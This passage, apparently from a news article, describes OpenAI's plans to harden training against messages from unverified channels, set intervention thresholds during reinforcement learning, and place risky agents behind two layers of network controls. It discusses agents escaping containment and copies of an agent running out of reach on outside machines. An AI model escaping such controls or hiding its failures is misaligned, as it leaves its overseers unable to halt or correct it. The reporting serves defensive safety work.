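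OpenAI also plans to change its training to make models more resistant to messages from unverified channels and more honest about their failures. It will set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during reinforcement learning. It also plans to evaluate models that it uses only internally, including those used as teachers for other models, which could help catch a harmful trait before it passes to a student model.

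To contain whatever the training misses, OpenAI is placing risky agents behind two independent layers of network controls, so that an agent that breaks through one should still not escape. This suits tests, where agents don't need to reach the outside world. But a hunter has to reach other people's machines to do its job. A tool that halts agents in OpenAI's data centres would not stop a copy already running on one of those machines.
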